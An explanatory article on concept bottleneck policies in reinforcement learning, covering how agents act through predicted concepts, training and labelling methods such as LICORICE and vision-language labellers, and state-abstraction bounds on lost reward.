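# Concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning: what is gained and lost when actions depend only on predicted concepts

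## How an agent chooses actions through predicted concepts

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Many agents today are neural networks that turn an image or a set of sensor readings directly into an action, and a human observer can learn very little from the numbers inside such a network about why the agent turned left rather than right. One proposed remedy is a concept bottleneck, a narrow layer in the middle of the network that holds a short list of variables with human names, such as "door open" or "ball velocity". The network computes these variables from its input, and the action depends only on them.

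### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

DoorKey, a small puzzle on which researchers have tested concept bottlenecks, illustrates the terms well. It belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. A wall splits the grid into two rooms. The agent, a red triangle, must pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and reach a goal square on the far side. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses grids from 5×5 to 8×8, and *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses one of 16×16.

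The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is open. The *observation* is what the agent receives of the state, such as a picture of the grid. Papers often write *s* for both. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent. MiniGrid has seven, including turning, stepping forward and picking things up. The *reward* is the number that the environment returns after an action. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a key-and-door variant of MiniGrid in which the agent gets no reward for collecting the key or unlocking the door. The agent gets 1 − 0.9 × (T / Tmax) for reaching the goal, where T is the number of steps it took and Tmax is the number allowed. An agent that uses a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91.

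A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. It usually gives each action a probability. Because rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, judging a policy means looking ahead, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies twenty steps away counts as about 0.82 now. The *value function* is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy:

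V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E takes the average over chance, both in the environment and in the policy. If we fix the first action *a* and let the policy choose from then on, the same sum gives the action value, Q(s, a). The difference between the two is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. For an agent that holds the key and faces the locked door, opening the door has a positive advantage and turning away has a negative one, although neither action earns an immediate reward.

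Many training methods use two networks. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates values that are used to train the actor. The best-known of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works in repeated rounds. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes one round. The actor plays for a while, and the algorithm stores what happened. The algorithm then uses the stored rewards and the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for every action the actor took. It changes the actor's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, and it changes the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between the critic's estimates and their targets.

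A single round of data is noisy, so a large policy change is risky. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), therefore clip the ratio between an action's new and old probability. If the old policy chose a good action with probability 0.30 and the clipping threshold is 0.2, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.36.

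After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so anyone who wants to understand the agent's decisions only has to examine the actor.

### From x-rays to control

The concept bottleneck comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already predicted human-named attributes first and the answer second in 2009, but networks that went directly from pixels to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. Their model has the form

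prediction = f(g(x))

where *g* maps the input *x* to a list of concepts and *f* maps that list to the answer. The conversion is simple. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the label people gave that concept.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) reports results on two image tasks. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical variables that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, as concepts. The jointly trained bottleneck did slightly better on this task than a standard network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441. The second task was identifying which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Here the bottleneck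 did somewhat worse, misnaming 19.9 percent of the birds against 17.5 percent for the standard network. So, at least for still images with good labels, making the model readable reduced accuracy only a little or not at all.

Control borrows the formula almost unchanged. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, write the policy as

π(s) = f(g(s))

Here *g* is the concept predictor, which maps the observation to predicted concept values, and *f* is the action head, which maps those values to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy of this form is a concept policy. (The letters are not universal: Grupen's thesis, below, uses *f* for the concept predictor.)

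The approach depends on the observation affecting the action only through *g*. Koh and colleagues contrast the bottleneck with two similar designs. In one, the network predicts concepts as a side task while a separate branch computes the answer, so overwriting a concept changes nothing. In the other, the final step receives both the concepts and the raw input. Overwriting a concept then has some effect, but the raw input still carries the old information, so nobody can change one concept in isolation. A DoorKey agent with this second design could report "door open: false" and still step through the doorway, because its action head also receives the pixels.

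Concept policies spread through reinforcement learning from 2022 onwards. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (*Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, 2022) used them to study how several agents coordinate, and Grupen (*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, 2023) presents this work at length. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained teams to play tag in simulation, then ran the policies on small wheeled robots. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) built agents for nine Atari games with successive bottlenecks: first the objects on the screen and their properties, then relations between objects such as distance and speed, then the action. Ye and colleagues reduced the labelling required, training a DoorKey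 agent with 300 concept labels where an earlier method used 4 million. Raman, Milani and Fang (*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied which concepts to include. All of these agents learned with PPO or its multi-agent variant, and nearly all were confined to small grid worlds, Atari games and other simulations. Raman and colleagues' healthcare task, insulin dosing, also uses a simulated patient.

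### One decision in DoorKey

Ye and colleagues describe DoorKey to the agent with twelve concepts. They use a small version with a four-by-four playable area and count coordinates from the top-left cell, (1, 1). Suppose the agent has picked up the key and stands directly in front of the locked door. A correct list of concept values might look like this.

| Concept | Number of possible values | Value now |
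|---|---|---|
| Agent position (x, y) | 5 for each coordinate | (2, 2) |
| Agent direction | 4 | right |
| Key position (x, y) | 6 for each coordinate | (0, 0) |
| Door position (x, y) | 5 for each coordinate | (3, 2) |
| Door open | 2 | false |
| Can move right | 2 | false |
| Can move down, left, up | 2 for each direction | true, true, true |

Three convolutional layers condense an image of the grid into a vector of features. A separate small classifier for each concept uses these features to assign a probability to every possible value, and the network keeps the most probable one. For example, if the classifier for "door open" gives 0.97 to false and 0.03 to true, the network passes on "false" without the probabilities. The action head, which has two layers of 64 units each, receives only the twelve concept values. It computes a score for every action and converts the scores into probabilities.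 In a well-trained agent, opening the door should now get most of the probability.

If the agent opens the door, "door open" becomes true in the next image, and so does "can move right", because the door no longer blocks the way. Given the new list, the action head should favour stepping forward.

A person can read the list of predicted concepts, but the networks on either side of it are harder to understand. The concept predictor is an ordinary image network, as opaque as any other. The action head is smaller, but its two layers of 64 units are still hard to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues go further and convert the action head into a decision tree, whose branches a person can follow. The list also helps locate errors. If the agent walks into a closed door, an observer can compare the list with the image. If the list wrongly describes the door as open, the fault lies in the concept predictor;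 if the list is right, it lies in the action head. Grupen gives a multi-agent version of this check, in which the concept estimates of two agents that collide may reveal which one had the other's position wrong.

An experimenter can also edit a predicted concept inside the network and observe how the action head responds. Ye and colleagues show two DoorKey situations in which they changed only the "door open" value, not the door itself, and the agent chose a different action in both.

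Whoever writes the concept list decides what the action head can respond to, and some of those decisions are easy to miss. The labelling instructions of Ye and colleagues give a missing key the position (0, 0). The key leaves the grid when the agent picks it up, so (0, 0) also indicates that the agent is carrying the key, which has no separate entry. The list has no entry for the goal either. The agent can still reach a goal that stays in the same place from one attempt to the next, because training can store the location in the action head's weights. If the goal moves, a concept policy with this list has no way to find out.

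### What a concept value can look like

Concepts can be binary, categorical or continuous, and one agent can use all three types. In the tag game of Zabounidis and colleagues, one team defends a goal that the other tries to reach. A defender predicts whether its target is close enough to tag (binary), which of three strategies the attackers are following (categorical), and the relative position and orientation of each opponent (continuous).

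The same quantity can be represented by different kinds of concepts. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and four numbers describe the state: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Ye and colleagues use these numbers as continuous concepts, while Raman and colleagues use fixed thresholds to convert them into twelve binary concepts. For the Atari game Pong, Ye and colleagues use seven categorical concepts with between 88 and 704 possible values each, while Raman and colleagues start with 228 binary concepts and let an algorithm pick a subset. A binary concept such as "the paddle is above the middle" is easier to understand than a coordinate but contains less information. Two heights on the same side of the threshold get the same value, and the action head cannot recover the difference unless another concept records it.

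A single image cannot show velocity, so when a concept is a velocity, the observation has to be a short stack of consecutive frames.

The predictor *g* can pass either hard or soft predictions to *f*. A *hard* prediction is a single chosen value, such as "open". A *soft* prediction is the probability or raw score behind that choice. If the predictor gives "door open" a probability of 0.55 in one frame and 0.98 in another, the action head receives "open" both times with hard predictions, but with soft predictions it receives the two probabilities and can learn to treat the doubtful case differently. The DoorKey agent of Ye and colleagues uses hard predictions. Koh and colleagues pass raw scores whenever *f* learns from predicted concepts rather than from the true labels. Soft values preserve more information, but that information may be unrelated to the named concept, and a person who reads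 "0.55" cannot be sure how the action head uses it. The distinction does not apply to continuous concepts, because their predictions are already numbers on a scale.

Zabounidis and colleagues call a model "hard" when the action depends on concepts alone and "soft" when the action head also receives a vector of unnamed features. Their "soft" model is therefore not a strict concept policy, whatever form its concept values take.

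### Two separate losses

A bottleneck discards information by design. How much this harms the agent depends on which part loses it, because the actor and the critic need quite different information.

The predicted concepts must contain enough information for the actor to pick a good action. Since π(s) = f(g(s)), two states with identical concept values get identical action probabilities, however different they look on the screen. This is called aliasing, and it is harmful when the two states call for different actions. How much reward does the actor lose to aliasing, and which concepts would prevent it?

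The critic has to predict future reward, which often requires more information than choosing an action. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, and its only concept is "the goal is to the right". The concept is true in every cell and moving right is always the best action, so the actor loses nothing by receiving only the concept. The value of a cell, however, depends on its distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that always moves right has a value of 1 in the cell next to the goal and about 0.39 nine cells further back. A critic that received only the concept would assign the same value to every cell, and its errors would pass into the advantages used to train the actor.

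The formula for a concept policy limits only the actor to predicted concepts. The critic can use other inputs because it doesn't choose actions. Ye and colleagues give their critic the image features, partly because they were concerned that predicted concepts alone would make its estimates less accurate. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Chen, 2025) instead uses concepts in value estimation, where they determine how a team's agents share credit for a result. How much less accurate is a critic that receives only concepts, and does this make the actor perform worse?

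## Training the concept predictor and the action head

The two parts of a concept policy learn from different signals. The action head can learn from reward, as any actor does. The concept predictor needs states that a person or a program has labeled with the true concept values, because reward does not tie its outputs to particular meanings. In a DoorKey agent, for example, nothing in the reward makes the predictor's eighth output mean "door open". Training methods differ in how they combine the two signals and in how many labels they use.

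### One loss for both parts

The simplest method trains both parts together on a single loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their tag-playing teams this way. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the loss is

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ L_C(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights of the network, those of *g* and those of *f*.

L_RL is the reinforcement learning algorithm's loss. With PPO, it contains the clipped objective, negated so that a better policy has a lower loss, and the critic's squared error. It also contains a small bonus for spread-out action probabilities, to keep the agent exploring.

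The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concept values are from the labels. For a continuous concept, it is the mean squared error. For a categorical concept, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the correct value. If the door is closed, the loss is about 0.03 when the predictor assigns "closed" a probability of 0.97, and about 3.5 when it assigns 0.03.

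The factor λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a loss of reward. The weights of *f* affect only L_RL, so λ matters for *g*, where the two terms can push the same weight in opposite directions. When λ is too small, the labels hardly influence *g*, and the output named "door open" can become whatever number is most useful to the action head, perhaps some mixture of the door and the key. Koh and colleagues point out that as λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network whose narrow layer merely has names attached. When λ is too large, *g* matches the labels whether or not they help the agent act. The concepts keep their meaning, but if the list omits something the task requires, the reward can no longer push *g* to encode it elsewhere, and the agent gets less reward.

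No value of λ suits every task. For their image classifiers, Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knee x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, in each case choosing the model with the best task accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *ConceptTree*, using a robot arm that looks at a scene and picks its next skill, such as opening a door or pouring. They weighted the task term instead of the concept term, so a larger weight puts less emphasis on predicting the concepts accurately. They scored each setting by completion rate, the share of an episode that passes before the first wrong skill. In a coffee-making task, the rate rose from 44 percent at a weight of 0 to 80 percent at a weight of 1. In a task with a cola can and a milk bottle, it peaked at 95 percent at a weight of 0.05 and had fallen to 74 percent at 0.5. The arm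 learned from expert demonstrations rather than reward, and each figure is for the best tree depth at that weight, which raises them all a little. Even so, the best weight differed widely between two tasks with the same robot and camera.

### Fixing the concepts first

The alternative is to train *g* on the labels alone, freeze its weights, and then train *f* on the output of *g*. Koh and colleagues call this a sequential bottleneck and show that it is the limit of the joint loss as λ goes to infinity. Reward never changes *g*, so optimizing for reward cannot pull the concept values away from their labels. Freezing *g* also makes it easier to use hard predictions, which put a step function in the middle of the network. Gradients cannot carry a training signal back through the step, but a frozen *g* doesn't need one.

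Because *f* trains on the output of *g*, it can adapt to the errors *g* makes. If *g* often misplaces the key by one column, for example, *f* can learn to rely more on other concepts. An action head trained on the true values isn't exposed to these errors until the agent is in use. Koh and colleagues also tested this version, which they called the independent bottleneck. On the x-rays, it had a root mean square error of 0.435, compared with 0.418 for sequential training. On the birds, the two were practically equal, with the independent bottleneck getting the species wrong 24.0 percent of the time and sequential training 24.3 percent.

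Joint training did better than sequential training on the birds, with an error rate of 19.9 percent, but no better on the x-rays, so freezing the concepts reduced accuracy in only one of the two tasks. But both tasks used a fixed set of images, and whatever *g* learned from the training images was likely to hold for the test images.

### Why labels cost more in control

An agent generates its own data, so the data change as it improves. Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task whose states are numbered outward from the start. An untrained policy stays among the low-numbered states, while a better one reaches higher-numbered states with concept values for which *g* may have had no training labels. Something similar can happen in DoorKey. An agent that acts at random seldom carries the key to the door and opens it, so images from its early attempts show few open doors. A predictor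 trained on these images and then frozen will be least reliable in the second room, which a competent agent has to cross every time.

Joint training avoids the problem by labelling every step of play, since every step enters the loss and needs its true concept values. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, the jointly trained DoorKey agent played for 4 million steps and needed a label for each. A person who took ten seconds over each image would need about fifteen months without a pause to label them all. In a simulator, unlike on a real robot with a camera, a program can read the true values from the game's internal state. This is why earlier work on concept policies could set aside the effort of labelling.

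Labels for photographs are also easier to clean. Koh and colleagues found the bird annotations noisy and corrected them by majority vote within each species. For example, if most of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. Majority voting of this kind can't determine whether a door is open, since that may change from one frame to the next.

### How LICORICE spends a label budget

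LICORICE, the algorithm of Ye and colleagues, trains *g*, freezes it and trains *f*, then repeats so that the labels keep up with the policy. The user sets a total budget of B labels and the number of rounds, M. One label lists all the concept values for one state, which in DoorKey means twelve values. With the DoorKey settings, B = 300 and M = 2, a round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm divides the budget equally, which gives each round 150 labels.
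2. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps each state it visits with a probability of 0.1 until it has ten times as many states as labels. That makes 1,500 candidates from about 15,000 steps. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and throwing most of them away leaves a more varied set. Ye and colleagues call this decorrelation.
3. The algorithm trains five separate concept predictors from scratch on the labels collected so far and measures how much their answers differ on each candidate. It requests labels for the 20 candidates with the largest disagreement, trains the five predictors again, and continues until it has spent the round's 150 labels.
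4. It trains *g* on the labels from all rounds so far, holding some back to decide when to stop.
5. It freezes *g* and trains *f* with PPO. The resulting policy collects the candidates for the next round.

For categorical concepts, the disagreement on a state *s* is

α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g̃ᵢ(s) = c]

Here N is the number of predictors, g̃ᵢ(s) is the value that the i-th one predicts, and the bracket counts 1 when that value equals *c* and 0 otherwise. The formula finds the most common answer and subtracts its share of the votes from 1. If three of the five predictors answer "open" and two answer "closed", α is 0.4; if all five agree, it is 0. For continuous concepts, the algorithm uses the variance of the predictions:

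α(s) = (1/(N−1)) Σᵢ (g̃ᵢ(s) − μ(s))²

with μ(s) as their mean. The reasoning is that the five predictors start from different random weights but learn from the same labels, so where their answers diverge, the labels have not yet settled the matter. The method has a blind spot, since five predictors can also agree on the same wrong answer, and the algorithm then has little reason to request a label for that state.

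Boxing and Pong, the two Atari games in the study, take five rounds, and here Ye and colleagues ran into trouble with the action head. It keeps its weights from one round to the next, and they observed that it could get stuck early on in a poor solution that later training did not undo. After the last round they therefore discard it, start a new one with random weights, and train that on top of the same frozen *g*. The loss for this final stage is

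L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + β KL[π_anchor(· | s), π_θ(· | s)]

where π_anchor is the policy from the last round and π_θ is the new one. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose a game had only two actions, and the anchor chose "up" with probability 0.9 while the new policy chose it with probability 0.5. The divergence would be about 0.37, and with the setting β = 0.01 it would add roughly 0.004 to the loss.

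The penalty keeps the new policy close to the anchor, and so among states that the labels cover. Without it, a new action head could learn to play in a way that leads to states unlike any in the labelled set, and *g*, which is now frozen, might predict their concepts wrongly.

### What a few hundred labels were enough for

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five tasks in which the agent receives images: PixelCartPole, DynamicObstacles, DoorKey, Boxing and Pong. PixelCartPole is CartPole with images in place of the four numbers that describe the state. In DynamicObstacles, the agent must reach a green square on a three-by-three grid without hitting two moving balls. Ye and colleagues trained every method five times with different random seeds and evaluated each trained agent over 100 episodes.

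The labels in these runs came from the simulators, which stood in for a perfect human annotator. For the two Atari games, earlier researchers had reverse-engineered the object positions, which left a little noise in the Boxing labels. Ye and colleagues set the label budgets by raising the number of labels until LICORICE reached 99 percent of the reward that PPO earned from the true concept values. In Pong, they also required a concept error below 0.25.

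The baseline is the joint method of Zabounidis and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues adapted to a single agent and trained with a concept label at every step. Rewards are fractions of the same reference reward. Concept error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong concept values in the other environments.

| Task | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, joint | Reward, LICORICE | Reward, joint | Concept error, LICORICE | Concept error, joint |
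|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Agents trained with LICORICE earned practically the same reward with 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels. Their concept predictions were less accurate, however, especially in Pong, where the agent earned the full reward with about a quarter of its concept values wrong.

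In some tasks, a smaller label budget reduces reward substantially. With 300 labels instead of 500, the PixelCartPole agent earned only 0.28 of the yardstick. In DoorKey, the agent earned 0.77 with 100 labels and 0.93 with 200. The label counts also leave out the labels used for tuning. Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each budget by comparing the reward and concept error of the finished agents, and measuring concept error requires true labels. A simulator provides these for free, but a team paying annotators would have to label extra states for every setting it tried.

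Ye and colleagues tested how much of the saving comes from choosing labels carefully by giving the same label budgets to three simpler methods. The first labels the first states the agent meets, the second labels states at the start of training but selects them by disagreement, and the third labels randomly chosen states throughout training. In PixelCartPole, none of them earned a reward above 0.36. In DoorKey, they earned 0.46, 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, so spreading labels at random over training worked better than choosing them carefully at the start, which fits the argument about shifting states. In each of the other three tasks, at least one simple method came within 0.04 of LICORICE's reward. However, none of the simple methods predicted concepts as accurately as LICORICE in the Atari games, where their lowest concept error was 0.14 in Boxing, against 0.05 for LICORICE, and 0.54 in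 Pong, against 0.24.

Ye and colleagues also removed the components of LICORICE one at a time in every task except Pong. Each cell gives the reward followed by the concept error.

| Task | Complete | One round only | No decorrelation | No selection by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.78 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.16 |
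| DynamicObstacles | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.00 |
| Boxing | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.09 |

The repeated rounds of labeling address the problem of shifting states, but removing them greatly reduced reward only in PixelCartPole. In DoorKey, a single round of labels from the initial policy was enough to reach a reward of 0.99. The playable area has sixteen cells, and even aimless play probably covers most of them. Removing the extra rounds did increase concept error in DoorKey and Boxing, so in those environments the rounds made the concepts more accurate but had little effect on reward.

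Decorrelation mattered most in DoorKey, which may be because it made the labelled states more varied. Ye and colleagues measured the average distance, in concept values, between each labelled state and its ten nearest neighbours in the labelled set, and found that decorrelation raised it from 0.25 to 1.12. In DynamicObstacles, where the balls keep moving and successive frames differ anyway, decorrelation made no clear difference.

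The 0.58 in DynamicObstacles is somewhat suspect. The concept error in those runs was zero to two decimal places, the same as for the complete algorithm, so the concept predictions were hardly worse on average. The standard deviation was 0.53 over five runs, about what three successful runs and two complete failures would produce. Selection by disagreement may have supplied a few rare states on which success depends, or two runs of PPO may have failed by chance. Five runs are too few to tell which. Other settings for the acceptance probability, the number of candidates and the number of predictors gave between 96 and 99.5 percent of the maximum reward, but that test also used DynamicObstacles, perhaps the easiest of the five tasks.

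### Labels from vision-language models

The labeling budget would matter less if a machine could supply the labels. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. They gave it each state that LICORICE selected, with detailed instructions for labeling every concept. The agents reached 83 percent of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88 percent in DynamicObstacles. In the other three tasks, they reached only 22 percent in Boxing, 13 percent in Pong and 6 percent in PixelCartPole.

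The errors for single concepts explain much of this. In PixelCartPole, GPT-4o estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well from four consecutive frames, with a mean squared error of 0.01 for each. The error was much larger for the cart's velocity (0.31) and the pole's angular velocity (0.63). These errors matter because keeping the pole upright depends on knowing how fast it is falling. In Boxing, the concepts are positions on a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and GPT-4o got between 67 and 93 percent of them wrong, depending on the concept, even with a tolerance of five pixels. It also made many mistakes in the simple grids. In DoorKey, it misjudged whether the door was open in 38 percent of the images, although a closed door is a solid yellow cell.

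Training did not remove GPT-4o's labeling errors. The DoorKey predictor got 31 percent of concept values wrong, and GPT-4o got 30 percent wrong on a sample of the same states. Adding labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34 to 22 percent as the budget rose from 1,000 to 3,000 labels.

Later systems mostly use the model differently. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, which uses GPT-4o to decide which features matter in a game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a program that computes those features from object outlines drawn by another tool, Segment Anything. The program calculates positions from the outlines, so no model has to estimate them from an image. It calculates speed, the quantity GPT-4o estimated worst in PixelCartPole, as the difference between two positions. The program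 is far too slow for reinforcement learning, so a small image network learns to reproduce its output from 7,000 frames. A decision tree then trains with PPO on the predicted features. In an Atari skiing game, a grid world and a highway simulator, the tree scored close to an agent that learned directly from pixels.

iTRACE's main weakness is that nobody has to check the program against the truth. iTRACE generates fifty programs and keeps one from the largest group with identical outputs. That group contained 72 percent of the programs in the skiing game, but only two of the fifty (4 percent) in each of the other two environments. Much of the variation came from different ways of scaling distances. In the grid world, the small network matched the chosen program's yes-or-no features at least 97 percent of the time, but it would have copied that program's mistakes too. *GRAIL* (2026) also has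 a language model write functions for concepts, such as "left", whose meaning varies between environments. It uses these functions to guide the learning of each concept in its own environment, so the learned concept can depart somewhat from a bad definition.

*CDE* (Mao, Liu et al., 2025) handles noisy concept labels by keeping them out of the policy's input. The agent learns to reconstruct concepts supplied by a vision-language model, and it earns an exploration reward that depends on how well it reconstructs them. The method tolerated label errors in five simulated manipulation tasks, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts at one task. However, the agent's actions do not depend only on the concepts, so the method has no concept bottleneck.

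The clearest evidence about a newer labeller comes from Wen and colleagues' work with a robot arm, which used GPT-5.1 to label between 11 and 21 yes-or-no concepts per task, such as "bread inside microwave", in images from a fixed camera. People had first reviewed the concept lists and removed anything ambiguous or invisible to the camera. A small network learned to predict these labels, and a decision tree chose the skill from the current and previous concept values. Completion rates were 95 percent for both the cola task and storing fruit and snacks, 85 percent for heating bread, and 37 percent for making coffee. Performance dropped substantially in all four tasks when Wen and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.1 labels with scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well an image matches a phrase.

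So the limit has moved for yes-or-no facts that are plainly visible in one image. It is unclear whether it has moved for coordinates and velocities, because none of these studies repeats PixelCartPole, Boxing or Pong with a newer model labelling the frames directly. Wen and colleagues warn that such labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations. Coffee-making involves both, with concepts such as whether a cup contains dark liquid, but we cannot tell from a completion rate whether the labels, the small network or the tree was at fault. Labelling was also easier for the arm than it is for a reinforcement learner, because all the arm's training images came from expert demonstrations. GPT-5.1 could label them once, with no improving policy to bring in new kinds of states.

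## What the policy loses when concepts merge different states

An agent with a perfect concept predictor can still lose reward to aliasing. This would happen to a DoorKey agent if the goal's location varied and the concept list did not include that location. More labels for the existing concepts would not help, because the predictions are already correct. The agent needs a better list, and choosing one requires a way to measure how much reward the agent loses with a given list.

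### Concepts as a state abstraction

Reinforcement learning researchers had a theory of merged states well before anyone built a concept policy. A *state abstraction* is a function that sorts a task's states into groups so that an algorithm can treat each group as a single state, usually to save computation. Raman and colleagues observe that a concept predictor also does this, because it groups together all states with the same concept values. Three yes-or-no concepts allow at most eight groups, however many images the game can produce.

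Some merging is harmless. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid called Upworld, ten cells high and four wide, where the agent can move left, right or up and earns reward only at the top. All cells in a row are equally far from the reward and have the same action values, so treating each row as one state reduces forty states to ten without reducing the reward the agent can earn. The agent doesn't even need to know its row to choose an action, because "up" is best in every cell. It needs the row only to predict how much reward it will earn.

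Upworld shows that an abstraction can preserve the best action without preserving the action values. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classify abstractions by what they preserve. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the five types of abstraction and what each guarantees. In the table, planning means computing a policy from a model that treats each group as one state. Q-learning is an algorithm that learns action values from experience, here with one set of values per group.

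| What the merged states share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the learned values may never settle |
| Only the best action | Not always | Not always |

In the bottom row, a concept policy with no loss exists but is difficult to find. It exists because all the states in a group share a best action, so the action head can output that action for the whole group.

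Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Turning left earns nothing and leads to a room where stepping forward earns 10 and ends the episode. Turning right earns 1 and leads to a room where stepping forward earns 2 and ends the episode. Stepping forward is best in both rooms, so a single concept value, "in a room", is enough to act well in either. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and turning right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But a planner that treats the two rooms as one state has to give them a single value, say their average of 6. Turning left then appears worth 5.4 and turning right 6.4, so the planner turns right. Merging the rooms therefore causes a mistake at the junction, even though the concepts describe the junction correctly.

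Walsh and colleagues give a grid-world example with the same outcome. The state consists of the agent's horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour anywhere, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. An abstraction therefore needs both coordinates and the colour to preserve the optimal values of all actions. It needs only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only the horizontal coordinate to preserve the best action alone. A planner that used only the horizontal coordinate in new versions of the task produced a suboptimal policy.

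Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work with such an abstraction. An algorithm that tried complete policies at the junction would collect 9 with one and 2.8 with the other, and keep the better one. PPO, which trained most of the concept policies described so far, partly shares this advantage because it changes the policy directly. But it relies on a critic, and a critic that receives only concepts can confuse the two rooms just as the planner does.

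### Abstraction error and its bound

Raman and colleagues turn this distinction into two conditions on a concept list. The weaker one requires any two states with different best actions to have different concept values. The stronger one requires the same of any two states with different action values. They use the weaker condition to guide their algorithm and the stronger one to obtain a guarantee.

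Few short lists satisfy the stronger condition exactly, so the guarantee depends on how badly a list violates it. The *Q-distance* between two states is the largest difference in value that any single action shows between them:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of | Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) |

The *abstraction error* ε of a concept predictor is the largest Q-distance between any two states that it merges:

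ε(g) = max of D(s, s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′)

In the junction example, stepping forward is worth 10 in one room and 2 in the other, so a predictor that merges the rooms has an abstraction error of at least 8.

Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under the best possible policy, and V_c(s) its value under the best policy that receives only the concepts. Raman and colleagues adopt a result that Abel and colleagues proved for state abstractions in general:

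V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Abel and colleagues derive each factor in the formula by analyzing a planner that treats each group as one state. A group's action values are averages over its members, so they can be wrong by up to ε for any one member. The planner also looks ahead, and each later step can add another error of up to ε, discounted by γ for every step into the future. The total error is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), which accounts for one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

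The factor of 2 comes from comparing two actions. The planner may overrate a poor action by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the action it picks can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes multiplies the loss by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

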